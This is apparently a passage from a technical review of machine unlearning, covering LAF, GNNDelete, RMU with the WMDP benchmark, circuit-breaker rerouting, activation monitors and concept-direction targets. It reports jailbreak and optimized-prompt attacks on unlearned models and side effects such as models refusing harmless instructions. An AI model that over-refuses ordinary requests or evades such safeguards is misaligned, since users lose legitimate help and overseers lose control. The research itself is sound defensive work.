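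### The alignment loss

To prevent such exchanges, the alignment loss compares each input's current representation with the original representation of the same input. Let $s(x)$ be the score that this comparison gives, based on cosine similarity. In the notation used here, Shen and colleagues define

$$L_{\text{RA}}=\sum_{x\in B_R}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(x)\big)}{\sum_{z\in B_F}\exp\big(s(z)/\tau\big)}.$$

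The logarithm of a fraction is a difference of logarithms, and the denominator is the same for every retained input. The loss therefore splits into two parts that share no terms:

$$L_{\text{RA}}=\sum_{x\in B_R}s(x)\;-\;|B_R|\,\log\sum_{z\in B_F}\exp\big(s(z)/\tau\big).$$

The first part depends only on the retained inputs and the second only on the forgotten ones. Unlike InfoNCE, $L_{\text{RA}}$ does not compare different inputs with each other. If every forgotten representation moved to where the retained ones lie, the loss would measure only how far each had turned from its own original direction. The loss is contrastive in that it rewards high similarity to the original representations for retained inputs and low similarity for forgotten ones.

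The gradients make the difference from InfoNCE plainer. For a retained input, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s(x)$ is always 1. For a forgotten input it is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RA}}}{\partial s(z)}=-\frac{|B_R|}{\tau}\,p(z),\qquad p(z)=\frac{\exp(s(z)/\tau)}{\sum_{z'\in B_F}\exp(s(z')/\tau)}.$$

The shares $p(z)$ add up to 1. When the forgotten inputs have similar scores, each has a share of about $1/|B_F|$. With batches of equal size, each forgotten input then has a weight of about $1/\tau$, compared with 1 for each retained input. InfoNCE would reduce the weight on a retained input that was already much closer to its original representation than to the negatives, but this loss keeps the weight at 1 regardless of the forgotten inputs.

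Unlike the temperature in InfoNCE, $\tau$ divides only the forgotten scores, and raising it mostly reduces the weight given to forgetting. For the small convolutional network used on the two simpler datasets, Shen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2 for sample removal and 20 for both class removal and wrong labels. For an 18-layer ResNet, a common deep architecture for images, they set it to 20 for both sample and class removal and 5 for wrong labels.

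Since a cosine runs from −1 to 1, forgetting can improve the loss by at most $2/\tau$ per retained input, which happens when every forgotten representation turns from its original direction to the opposite one. At $\tau=20$ this gain is 0.1, so it can offset an average drop of at most 0.1 in the retained cosines. At $\tau=2$ it can offset a drop of up to 1, enough to leave the retained vectors at right angles to their originals.

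### Which way the score runs

In both the paper and their conference slides, Shen and colleagues make clear that they want the old and new extractors to agree on retained data and differ on forgotten data. Whether training should minimize or maximize $L_{\text{RA}}$ to achieve this depends on what $s$ means, and the published description is inconsistent. Shen and colleagues minimize the loss in the main text but write in the appendix that LAF "maximizes" it. They call $s$ a "cosine similarity loss", which could mean the cosine itself or 1 minus the cosine.

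Two readings of the loss keep retained representations near their originals and move forgotten ones away. In one, $s$ is 1 minus the cosine, a measure of disagreement, and training must minimize the loss. In the other, $s$ is the cosine, and training must maximize the loss. Minimizing the loss with $s$ as the cosine would do the opposite, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracies LAF achieved. The first reading fits the main text better, but the signs printed there are unreliable, since the formula for training the VAEs minimizes a log-likelihood that training ought to maximize.

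The two readings treat retained inputs identically but distribute the push on forgotten inputs differently. For example, a batch might contain two retained inputs, whose features have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with their original features, and two forgotten inputs, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1. The first forgotten input's features have hardly moved, while the second's have already moved a long way. The table gives the size of the weight on each input's cosine.

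| Input | Cosine | $s=1-\cos$, $\tau=2$ | $s=\cos$, $\tau=2$ | $s=1-\cos$, $\tau=20$ | $s=\cos$, $\tau=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retained | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forgotten, hardly moved | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Forgotten, far from original | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.051 | 0.049 |

For $\tau=2$ and $s=1-\cos$, the retained sum is $0.1+0.2=0.3$ and the forgotten part is $2\log(e^{0.05}+e^{0.45})=1.93$. The loss is therefore $0.3-1.93=-1.63$, and training lowers it. With $s=\cos$, the retained sum is $1.7$ and the forgotten part happens to be the same, so the loss is $1.7-1.93=-0.23$, and training raises it.

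The loss gives more weight to forgotten inputs that have moved further if the score is 1 minus the cosine, and to those that have moved less if the score is the cosine. The second pattern seems more useful for unlearning, since an input that has not moved has not yet been unlearned. But the ratio between the weights of any two forgotten inputs is at most $e^{2/\tau}$, which is 2.7 at $\tau=2$ and 1.1 at $\tau=20$, so the choice of reading makes little difference for most of the published settings.

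It matters even less once the gradient reaches the features. The size of the gradient on a feature vector $h$ is the weight on its cosine times $\sin\theta/\|h\|$, and $\sin\theta$ is 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0.99 for a cosine of 0.1. At $\tau=2$ and equal vector lengths, the first reading gives a gradient of 0.60 for the input whose features have moved further from the original and 0.17 for the other. The second reading gives 0.40 and 0.26, so the input that has moved further still gets the larger gradient.

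### Alternating steps and optional repair

LAF starts from the original network, with both VAEs trained and frozen. In each round, it samples as many retained inputs as there are forgotten ones, updates the extractor with $L_{\text{UE}}$, and then updates it with $L_{\text{RA}}$. This order helps because the gradient of the cosine is zero while the features are in their original positions. $L_{\text{UE}}$ moves the features from the first step because reconstruction is imperfect.

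If some retained images have labels, the LAF+R variant adds a final epoch (one pass over the data) of supervised training. This step can change the head as well as the extractor, so it can correct errors that remain after alignment to the old head.

### Accuracy on four image datasets

Shen and colleagues tested LAF on the handwritten digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, small greyscale pictures of clothing (FASHION), and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They used the three tasks described earlier: removing samples from classes 5 to 9, removing class 0, and removing wrongly labelled images, which made up 60% of the training images in classes 0 to 4.

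Label-Agnostic Forgetting compares its method, LAF, with retraining and six other methods, all of which use labels, over five random seeds. The simplest, NegGrad, trains normally on retained data and reverses the gradient on forgotten data. Two methods train the unlearned network to match or avoid the outputs of teacher networks. The other three retrain on fragments of the data, shift the decision boundaries, or reverse weight changes recorded during training. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, measured only on the retained classes when whole classes are removed.

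| Task | Dataset | Retrained | LAF | LAF+R | NegGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample removal | DIGITS | 99.04 | 97.30 | 98.89 | 98.62 |
| | FASHION | 90.23 | 87.53 | 90.51 | 89.18 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 87.20 | 82.22 | 84.74 | 83.51 |
| | SVHN | 93.41 | 92.32 | 93.56 | 91.54 |
| Class removal | DIGITS | 98.81 | 98.03 | 99.05 | 98.86 |
| | FASHION | 92.66 | 89.73 | 91.95 | 89.70 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 87.01 | 82.38 | 87.15 | 57.55 |
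| | SVHN | 94.07 | 85.80 | 91.96 | 76.92 |
| Wrong labels | DIGITS | 98.83 | 91.48 | 98.45 | 98.27 |
| | FASHION | 88.15 | 81.21 | 87.71 | 85.96 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 64.74 | 47.57 | 51.73 | 29.97 |
| | SVHN | 93.38 | 89.33 | 90.51 | 17.46 |

LAF fell short of retraining in all twelve rows, by between 1 and 17 points, which is respectable for a method that uses no labels. In sample removal, its results on the forgotten images were also roughly the same as retraining's. On SVHN, for example, the LAF network classified 76.1% of them correctly and the retrained network 75.2%. The success rate of the membership inference attack was within two points of the retrained network's on all four datasets.

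Part of LAF's shortfall may come from shorter training rather than from unlearning. LAF started from the original networks, which trained for 10 epochs on the two simpler datasets and 20 on the others. The retrained networks it had to match trained for twice as long, 20 and 40 epochs respectively.

The largest gaps between LAF and retraining are in the task with wrong labels. LAF holds retained features near those of a network that learned from the mislabelled images, and it keeps that network's head. Errors that the wrong labels caused on other images can therefore survive in both the features and the head. One epoch of supervised repair (LAF+R) closes most of the gap on DIGITS and FASHION, but LAF+R is still 13 points behind retraining on CIFAR-10.

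NegGrad does as well as LAF or better on the two simpler datasets, but much worse in several tests on the harder ones. Some of the other competitors fail so badly that their settings probably did not suit the task, so outperforming them is weak evidence for LAF. Shen and colleagues kept each method's published unlearning settings and tuned the others. After sample removal on CIFAR-10, SCRUB, one of the teacher methods, had 25% test accuracy and recognised less than 1% of the forgotten images, whereas a retrained network recognises 78%.

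Label-Agnostic Forgetting reports that LAF+R has the best score in 19 of 44 comparisons and the second best in 15. The comparisons don't include the original network after one epoch of supervised training alone, so the scores don't show how much of the success comes from LAF and how much from the repair. For class removal on SVHN, the LAF+R results match those of the competitor SISA to the last digit, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

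### What happens without each loss

In an ablation study, Shen and colleagues ran LAF once without $L_{\text{RA}}$ and once without $L_{\text{UE}}$ to see what each loss contributes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured on test images of the retained and removed classes for class removal and on all test images for sample removal.

| Dataset | Version | Retained classes | Removed class | Sample removal, test |
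|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | Full LAF | 98.03 | 0.26 | 97.30 |
| | Without $L_{\text{RA}}$ | 13.97 | 62.04 | 22.06 |
| | Without $L_{\text{UE}}$ | 98.88 | 0.41 | 98.81 |
| FASHION | Full LAF | 91.54 | 2.46 | 87.53 |
| | Without $L_{\text{RA}}$ | 9.15 | 1.53 | 50.67 |
| | Without $L_{\text{UE}}$ | 91.39 | 8.65 | 81.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full LAF | 82.38 | 2.15 | 82.22 |
| | Without $L_{\text{RA}}$ | 33.02 | 3.60 | 84.67 |
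| | Without $L_{\text{UE}}$ | 7.63 | 34.93 | 82.12 |
| SVHN | Full LAF | 85.80 | 0.33 | 92.32 |
| | Without $L_{\text{RA}}$ | 9.54 | 2.19 | 40.76 |
| | Without $L_{\text{UE}}$ | 61.13 | 0.17 | 91.41 |

The 91.54 for FASHION does not match the 89.73 in the main comparison. It is identical, including the standard deviation, to LAF's retain accuracy in the sample-removal task. The gap between 91.54 and 89.73 is small compared with the effects in the table.

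Without the alignment loss, class removal ruined accuracy on the retained data. On DIGITS it also failed to remove the class, as the network still classified 62% of the zeros correctly, with wide variation between runs. In the task with wrong labels, test accuracy on the two simpler datasets fell to 11% and 8%.

In sample removal on FASHION, the network without $L_{\text{RA}}$ classified 82% of the forgotten images correctly but only 44% of the retained ones. All the forgotten images came from classes 5 to 9. If the network did equally well on the retained images of those classes, its accuracy on classes 0 to 4 was about 20%. The extractor loss therefore did the most harm to the classes from which nothing was removed, as one would expect from a loss that does not depend on which retained input a representation belongs to.

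CIFAR-10 is the exception, since leaving out the alignment loss $L_{\text{RA}}$ did no harm there in sample removal. $L_{\text{UE}}$ alone evidently did not disturb the retained features much, so there was little to realign. In the task with wrong labels, dropping $L_{\text{RA}}$ lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about 3 points. The benefit of alignment thus depends on how much damage the forgetting step does, which differs widely between datasets.

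The alignment loss can also cause forgetting without $L_{\text{UE}}$. On DIGITS, it alone reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0.41%, with retained accuracy of 98.88%. The half of the loss that acts on forgotten data evidently has a strong effect over a whole training run, even at $\tau=20$. The membership attack succeeded 24% of the time on this network, close to the 26% for the retrained one, compared with 52% for full LAF. In sample removal on DIGITS, leaving out $L_{\text{UE}}$ raised test accuracy from 97.3% to 98.8%. Shen and colleagues attribute LAF's weaker results on this dataset to excessive removal of forgotten information, and the ablation suggests that $L_{\text{UE}}$ is the cause.

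The benefit of $L_{\text{UE}}$ is clearer on FASHION, where the network still recognised 8.65% of the removed class without it. But removing it in the CIFAR-10 task with wrong labels changed retain and forget accuracy by no more than 0.01 points.

The strangest result is for class removal on CIFAR-10 with the alignment loss alone. The network correctly classified 7.63% of images from the retained classes, below the 10% expected from random guessing, and 34.93% of images from the removed class. A network with the same head would be very unlikely to do so badly if its retained features still pointed close to their original directions, so either training failed to keep them there or the published figure is wrong. This failure did not occur in sample removal on CIFAR-10, which used the same loss and the same $\tau$. Shen and colleagues do not discuss the low accuracy on the retained classes.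 They cite only the high accuracy on the removed class, as evidence that $L_{\text{UE}}$ helps forgetting.

$L_{\text{RA}}$ both anchors retained inputs and pushes forgotten ones, so removing it removes both effects. A cleaner test, which the ablation does not include, would drop only the forgotten half and keep the sum over retained inputs, which is the plain alignment term with cosine distance. The collapses in class removal are still good evidence for anchoring, since losing the additional push on forgotten inputs is unlikely to make retained accuracy fall by 80 points.

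### Weaknesses in class removal and running time

Shen and colleagues name incomplete class removal as a limitation and attribute it to the missing labels. The problem is small in terms of accuracy, since LAF networks still recognised between 0.3% and 2.4% of the removed class and LAF+R networks almost none of it. The LAF and retrained networks differ more under the membership attack, which on CIFAR-10 succeeded 50% of the time against the LAF network and 68% against the retrained one. On DIGITS, its success rate was 26 percentage points higher against the LAF network than against the retrained one.

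A plot of the FASHION representations shows that class removal with LAF can come close to retraining without matching it. In the retrained network, images from the removed T-shirt class move towards the shirts and partly overlap with them. After LAF, they split into two groups, one almost entirely among the shirts, as in the retrained network, and the other at the boundary between shirts and dresses.

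LAF's other admitted weakness is speed. On DIGITS and FASHION, it took slightly longer than all seven alternatives, including retraining from scratch, so a developer who kept the labels has little reason to use it there. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it was much faster than retraining and about average among the other methods. Training $V$ takes nearly half the running time, but a developer can do it once, in advance, for all later requests. Memory is less of a concern because the two VAEs together have 150,000 parameters, compared with 11.3 million in the ResNet.

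### GNNDelete, an earlier method for graphs

A year before LAF, *GNNDelete* (Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2023) paired a forgetting term with a term that preserves original representations. It did this for graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each node from the node's own features and its neighbours' vectors. Such a network can predict whether two people in a social network know each other by comparing their vectors. If one of them asks to have the connection between them deleted, the vectors of both people and of everyone near them may still reflect it.

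GNNDelete freezes the trained network's weights and inserts a small trainable layer after each existing layer. The new layers act only on nodes near a deleted edge. Let $u$ and $v$ be the nodes that the edge connected, $h$ a node's original vector, $h'$ its new one, and $S$ the surrounding nodes. Apart from averaging, the loss at each layer is

$$L=\lambda\,\big\|(h'_u,h'_v)-(h_p,h_q)\big\|^2+(1-\lambda)\sum_{w\in S}\|h'_w-h_w\|^2,$$

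where $p$ and $q$ are two randomly chosen nodes. The first term makes the formerly connected pair look like any random pair. The second is an alignment term with squared distance. Cheng and colleagues report improvements of up to 38.8% over earlier graph methods, and on one graph their method needed 12.3 times less time than retraining.

The forgetting term had a poor target. In *Unlink to Unlearn*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) deleted 5% of a graph's edges with GNNDelete and found that the predicted probability fell for 92.4% of the edges that should have stayed. A retrained network's predictions for those edges mostly did not change. Connected nodes tend to be similar, so a network that never received a deleted edge would still rate its two nodes as more likely to be connected than a random pair, just as a retrained classifier still recognises a forgotten 7. Forcing the pair to look random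 adds noise, which spreads to neighbouring nodes.

Tan and colleagues also criticize the alignment term because the network computed the original vectors with the deleted edge in place, so matching them preserves information about that edge. In their experiments, however, alignment alone scored close to retraining. They measured the probability that a network ranks a real edge above a false one, using four graphs with three architectures each. GNNDelete averaged 0.909, GNNDelete without its forgetting term averaged 0.954, and retraining averaged 0.959. Their own method, which deletes the edges from the input graph and leaves every weight unchanged, averaged 0.958. They suggest that removing a small number of edges may barely affect what the network learns, in which case the original weights are already close to what retraining would produce.

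## Keeping language-model activations in place

In a language model, the alignment and forgetting terms usually apply to hidden states, the token vectors at an intermediate layer. Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy whose weights change. At each step, both copies process a batch of retained text, and the alignment term keeps the second copy's hidden states close to the frozen copy's. The second copy also processes a batch of text to be forgotten, and the forgetting term moves its hidden states for that text towards a target.

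A designer has to choose that target and a body of text that represents everything the model should keep. Both choices affect how the unlearned model behaves on text outside the forget set.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU and the WMDP questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a model that could explain how to culture yeast but not how to make anthrax. They trained the model on related documents and none of the WMDP questions, because the method was supposed to remove a whole field of knowledge using limited samples.

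Write $h_t$ for the changing model's vector at token $t$, $h_{o,t}$ for the original model's vector at the same token, and $|x|$ for the number of tokens in text $x$. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_t-c\,u\|^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\|h_t-h_{o,t}\|^2\Big].$$

The first term gives every token of every forgotten text the same target, $c\,u$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the alignment term.

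RMU moves the activations for forgotten text in roughly the same direction in every run on a given model because of how Li and colleagues draw the random direction $u$. They draw each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 and scale the result to length 1, so no entry is negative. In thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75, while two drawn evenly from all directions are nearly perpendicular.

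The constant $c$ sets the target's length. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that lengthening the vectors of hazardous text in early layers makes them hard for later layers to process. One likely reason is that later blocks change the direction of a long vector less. Adding a perpendicular output of length 5 turns a vector of length 5 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 50 by about 6 degrees.

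Li and colleagues used $c=50$ in CUT, the first version of their method, which they simplified into RMU in April 2024, according to the project notes on Ecosyste.ms. For CUT, they set $\alpha$ to 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. The example RMU code in Bau Lab's *AI Safety* uses $c=6.5$ and $\alpha=1{,}200$.

A simple case shows what $\alpha$ does. Suppose an update could only add the same vector $\delta$ to every token's representation, and let $g=c\,u-h_o$ be the gap between a forgotten vector and its target. The loss is then $\|\delta-g\|^2+\alpha\|\delta\|^2$, which is lowest at

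$$\delta=\frac{g}{1+\alpha}.$$

Every vector moves an eighth of the way to the target with $\alpha=7$, but less than a thousandth of the way with $\alpha=1{,}200$. A large $\alpha$ thus rules out changes that affect all text equally, so training has to produce changes that affect forgotten text but not retained text.

Li and colleagues compute the loss at a single layer and update only that layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to unlearn in larger models. They alternate between biology and cybersecurity updates to remove both subjects. The table gives their results on three open models from 2023. WMDP and MMLU figures are accuracies in per cent, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 grades.

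| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell close to 25%, the level of random guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell by one or two points. On Zephyr-7B, three older methods did much worse. SCRUB, for example, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and reduced the MT-Bench score to 1.43.

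### Representation rerouting

Representation rerouting is the main technique in Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, which are meant to stop harmful replies even when an attacker has bypassed a chat model's refusals. It keeps RMU's two-part loss, but instead of using a random target, it makes the vectors for harmful text perpendicular to the original model's vectors for the same text. Zou and colleagues considered a random target unnecessary and found that RMU's scale constant needed a lot of tuning.

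Let $h$ be a vector from harmful text and $r$ a vector from retained text, with $h_o$ and $r_o$ for the original model's versions. At step $t$ of $T$, the loss is

$$L_t=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h,h_o)\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\|r-r_o\|.$$

The maximum stops training from turning a vector past the perpendicular. Over Zou and colleagues' 150 training steps, the ratio of the forgetting weight to the alignment weight falls from 299:1 at the first step to 3:1 halfway and 1:1 at the end. Starting with a low alignment weight makes sense because there is no displacement to correct yet.

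In this loss, $\alpha$ multiplies both terms, so unlike RMU's $\alpha$ it doesn't affect the balance between them. Zou and colleagues set it to 5 for Mistral-7B and 10 for Llama-3-8B. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, would mostly cancel out this difference.

Equal weights at the end of training do not mean equal forces. The cosine's gradient is at most $1/\|h\|$ in size, against 1 for the unsquared distance. If an update shifts a harmful and a retained vector by the same amount, the pull back on the retained vector exceeds the largest possible push on the harmful one once

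$$t>\frac{2T}{\|h\|+1}.$$

This happens after step 50 for vectors of length 5 and after step 5 for vectors of length 50. Any later forgetting has to come from changes that mainly affect the harmful text.

Zou and colleagues train LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights, because this was more stable and preserved ability better than changing the weights directly. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so they don't need a second full copy of the weights. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

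Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, but the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real conversations rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral-7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3-8B. The refusal rates for the modified models include garbled replies.

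Zou and colleagues also tried other forgetting terms. RMU's term, unlike the cosine term, did not converge on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, it reduced attack success further than the cosine term did (2.8% against 7.0%), but the MT-Bench score was lower (7.1 against 7.5).

Another variant drew a new random target at every step. It worked on Llama-3-8B when the targets had only positive entries, because such vectors share a common direction and successive steps mostly push the same way. It failed when the targets were centred on zero, because the steps cancelled out, as in the run with changing targets in *Beyond Forgetting*.

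Although the rerouting loss does not depend on vector length, the vectors of harmful text often became much longer. This is consistent with the earlier derivation, which showed that a gradient step on a cosine can only lengthen a vector. Part of rerouting's effect may therefore come from the same lengthening that RMU produces on purpose.

Monitoring a model's activations would avoid the alignment problem because it leaves them unchanged. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, on the same data used for rerouting, to halt generation when a token's representation looks harmful. When both methods had about the same rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 14.3% of the time against the better classifier and 11.2% against rerouting. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. The attacks were not tailored to the classifiers, so the real gap may be larger.

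### Replacing both distances with cosines

The cosine version of RMU that Atil and colleagues published in May 2026 has the following loss for dangerous knowledge:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\big(1-\cos(h_t,u)\big)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\big(1-\cos(h_t,h_{o,t})\big)\Big].$$

The scale $c$ disappears, so the forgetting term no longer asks for the long vectors that Li and colleagues thought were responsible for forgetting.

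At the same time, Atil and colleagues introduced a reinforcement-learning rule to adjust $\alpha$ during training, because they had found that its best value varied widely between models and datasets.

They score the result by combining WMDP accuracy $a$ and MMLU accuracy $m$, each corrected for guessing:

$$S=\frac{1-a}{0.75}\cdot\frac{m-0.25}{0.75}.$$

This form holds when both accuracies are at least 25%. A model already scores well above zero before unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* reports 55.7% on WMDP and 59.6% on MMLU for the original Mistral-7B, which gives a score of about 0.27. If unlearning reduced WMDP accuracy to 25% and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, the score would be 0.46, roughly the ceiling for this model.

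| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine version has the best score on three of the four models. On Mistral-7B it is close to the ceiling, which suggests that forgetting does not require explicitly lengthening the vectors. Its score of 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B means that MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, since the other factor could be zero only if the model answered every WMDP question correctly. The cosine version evidently ruined that model, as adaptive RMU ruined Mistral-7B.

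The rule for adjusting $\alpha$ may have contributed. As Atil and colleagues describe it, the rule favours values of $\alpha$ that lower the total loss. For any given weights, a smaller $\alpha$ always lowers the total because the alignment term is never negative, so the rule can weaken the protection of retained text. Atil and colleagues did not test the cosine loss with a fixed $\alpha$, so their gains and their failure could come from either the cosine loss or the rule.

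RMU itself had almost no effect on three of these models, though it had a larger effect on the 2023 models. Poor tuning of $c$ and $\alpha$ is one possible cause, but unlearning also seems harder in some models. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a method with a random target reduced WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 34.0% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 64.4% to 58.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

The cosine loss reduced toxic language by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues argue that models store facts in fairly specific places, whereas the tendency to write abuse is spread over many layers. For most pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, the directions their toxicity probes found had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so no single target could work for the whole network.

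For toxicity, they therefore used a different forgetting term,

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\big(w_i^\top h^{(i)}_{\text{last}}\big)^2\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the probe's direction at layer $i$ and $h^{(i)}_{\text{last}}$ is the last token's vector there. The term is zero when that vector has no component along the toxicity direction, and it leaves the rest of the vector free. RMU, by contrast, replaces the whole vector.

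This reduced toxicity by 6–24% when applied to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying it to one or two layers had little effect, and the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. The combined score, calculated with freedom from toxicity instead of the WMDP factor, rose from 0.34 to 0.43 on that model, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three.

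### Side effects of the forgetting target

If forgotten text can move towards a random direction, it can also move towards a meaningful one. *Beyond Forgetting* starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode concepts such as truth or refusal as directions. To find one, Dang and colleagues trained a linear probe on two contrasting sets of prompts and scaled its weights to a vector $w$ of length 1. They then unlearned WMDP's subjects with one of two targets for the forgotten vectors:

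$$h_o+c\,w\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_o-c\,(h_o^\top w)\,w.$$

Addition moves the activations of forgotten text along the concept's direction. Ablation shrinks their component in that direction and removes it completely at $c=1$. Both methods use RMU's squared-distance alignment term, with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

The effects extended well beyond the forgotten subjects. When Dang and colleagues added a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B, WMDP accuracy fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. These scores would usually indicate successful unlearning, but the model also refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. Ablating the direction instead reduced refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9% and lowered MMLU accuracy by almost nine points.

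Other side effects were useful. Adding a truthfulness direction raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%, and ablating it lowered accuracy to 26.1%. A direction associated with naming capitals raised accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0% when the prompt named a country without stating the task.

Dang and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the capitals task fell from 24.6% to 8.4% when the target was a direction for antonyms, to 0.7% when it was a direction for people's languages, and to 11.2% even when it was a random direction. These results contradict their statement that unrelated tasks were unaffected.

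A random direction did worse damage in one run on Mistral-7B. When asked to label positive sentences as positive or negative, the unlearned model gave neither answer for 93.2% of them, while the original model always gave one of the two. The unlearned model's MMLU score fell by eight points, which is a serious loss but a poor measure of how completely it failed at this simple task.

Dang and colleagues prove that a vector drawn uniformly from all directions is unlikely to align with any given concept. In 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr-7B's hidden states, the cosine between the vector and the concept's direction lies between −0.05 and 0.05 with at least 98.8% probability. The proof does not cover the positive vectors that Li and colleagues draw for RMU, which lie within a narrower range of directions. The sentiment result shows that a target perpendicular to a concept can still do harm.

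The most familiar side effect is gibberish. When Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned Yi-34B with automatically optimized prompts, it produced meaningless text even after 2,500 optimization steps, while the same attack succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. Despite this apparent safety benefit, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* that gibberish makes it obvious that a developer has removed something and may still allow extraction.

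Their alternative replaces the random target with the outputs of a blurred copy of the original model, in which each token spreads its attention more evenly over the preceding text. Blurring reduces the copy's confidence in factual words much more than in grammatical ones such as "is" and "the", so a model trained to match the copy on forgotten text can still write coherent sentences.

The methods that act on hidden states all take the original model as the reference for retained text. The table compares their other choices.

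| Method | Reference | Alignment measure | Target for forgotten text | Layer of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Original model | Squared distance | One fixed random vector | One intermediate layer |
| Representation rerouting | Original model | Distance | Perpendicular to the original vector | Layers 10 and 20 |
| Cosine version of RMU | Original model | Cosine | One fixed random direction, any length | One layer, as in RMU |
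| Toxicity unlearning | Original model | Cosine | Perpendicular to the toxicity direction | Nine layers |
| Addition | Original model | Squared distance | Original vector plus a concept direction | One intermediate layer |
| Ablation | Original model | Squared distance | Original vector with less of a concept direction | One intermediate layer |

### What the retained text leaves unprotected

An alignment term can hold activations in place only on the text it receives. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to represent general knowledge. Wikitext is still a common choice, and both Atil and colleagues and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) use it.

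Li and colleagues had also collected text closer to the forgotten subjects, including general biology papers and documents on ordinary programming. They did not use it, because RMU worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the forgotten text. They feared that similar text would lead the model to relearn the knowledge it was supposed to lose.

Accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell as a result. The table shows percentage accuracy on individual MMLU subjects before and after unlearning with CUT, the first version of RMU.

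| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| All subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models lost nearly all their measurable knowledge of introductory virology, which a nurse or a student might need. Such a loss barely changes the overall score. If all 57 subjects count equally, a 30-point drop in one lowers the average by about half a point.

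The damage depends on how close the removed and retained subjects are. When Li and colleagues removed physics from Zephyr-7B, accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%, although it had little room to fall. When they removed international and professional law, accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

An extension of the earlier calculation shows how missing terms could cause this. Suppose an update adds a vector $v$ to the representation of every token that belongs to a technical term such as "plasmid". Let $p$ be the share of retained tokens that belong to the term, and consider only its occurrences in the forgotten text. The loss is $\|v-g\|^2+\alpha p\|v\|^2$, with its minimum at

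$$v=\frac{g}{1+\alpha p}.$$

If the term never occurs in the retained text, then $p=0$ and $v=g$, so the term's vectors move all the way to the target whatever the value of $\alpha$. They move just as far in a harmless question about plasmids, because the update depends only on the term.

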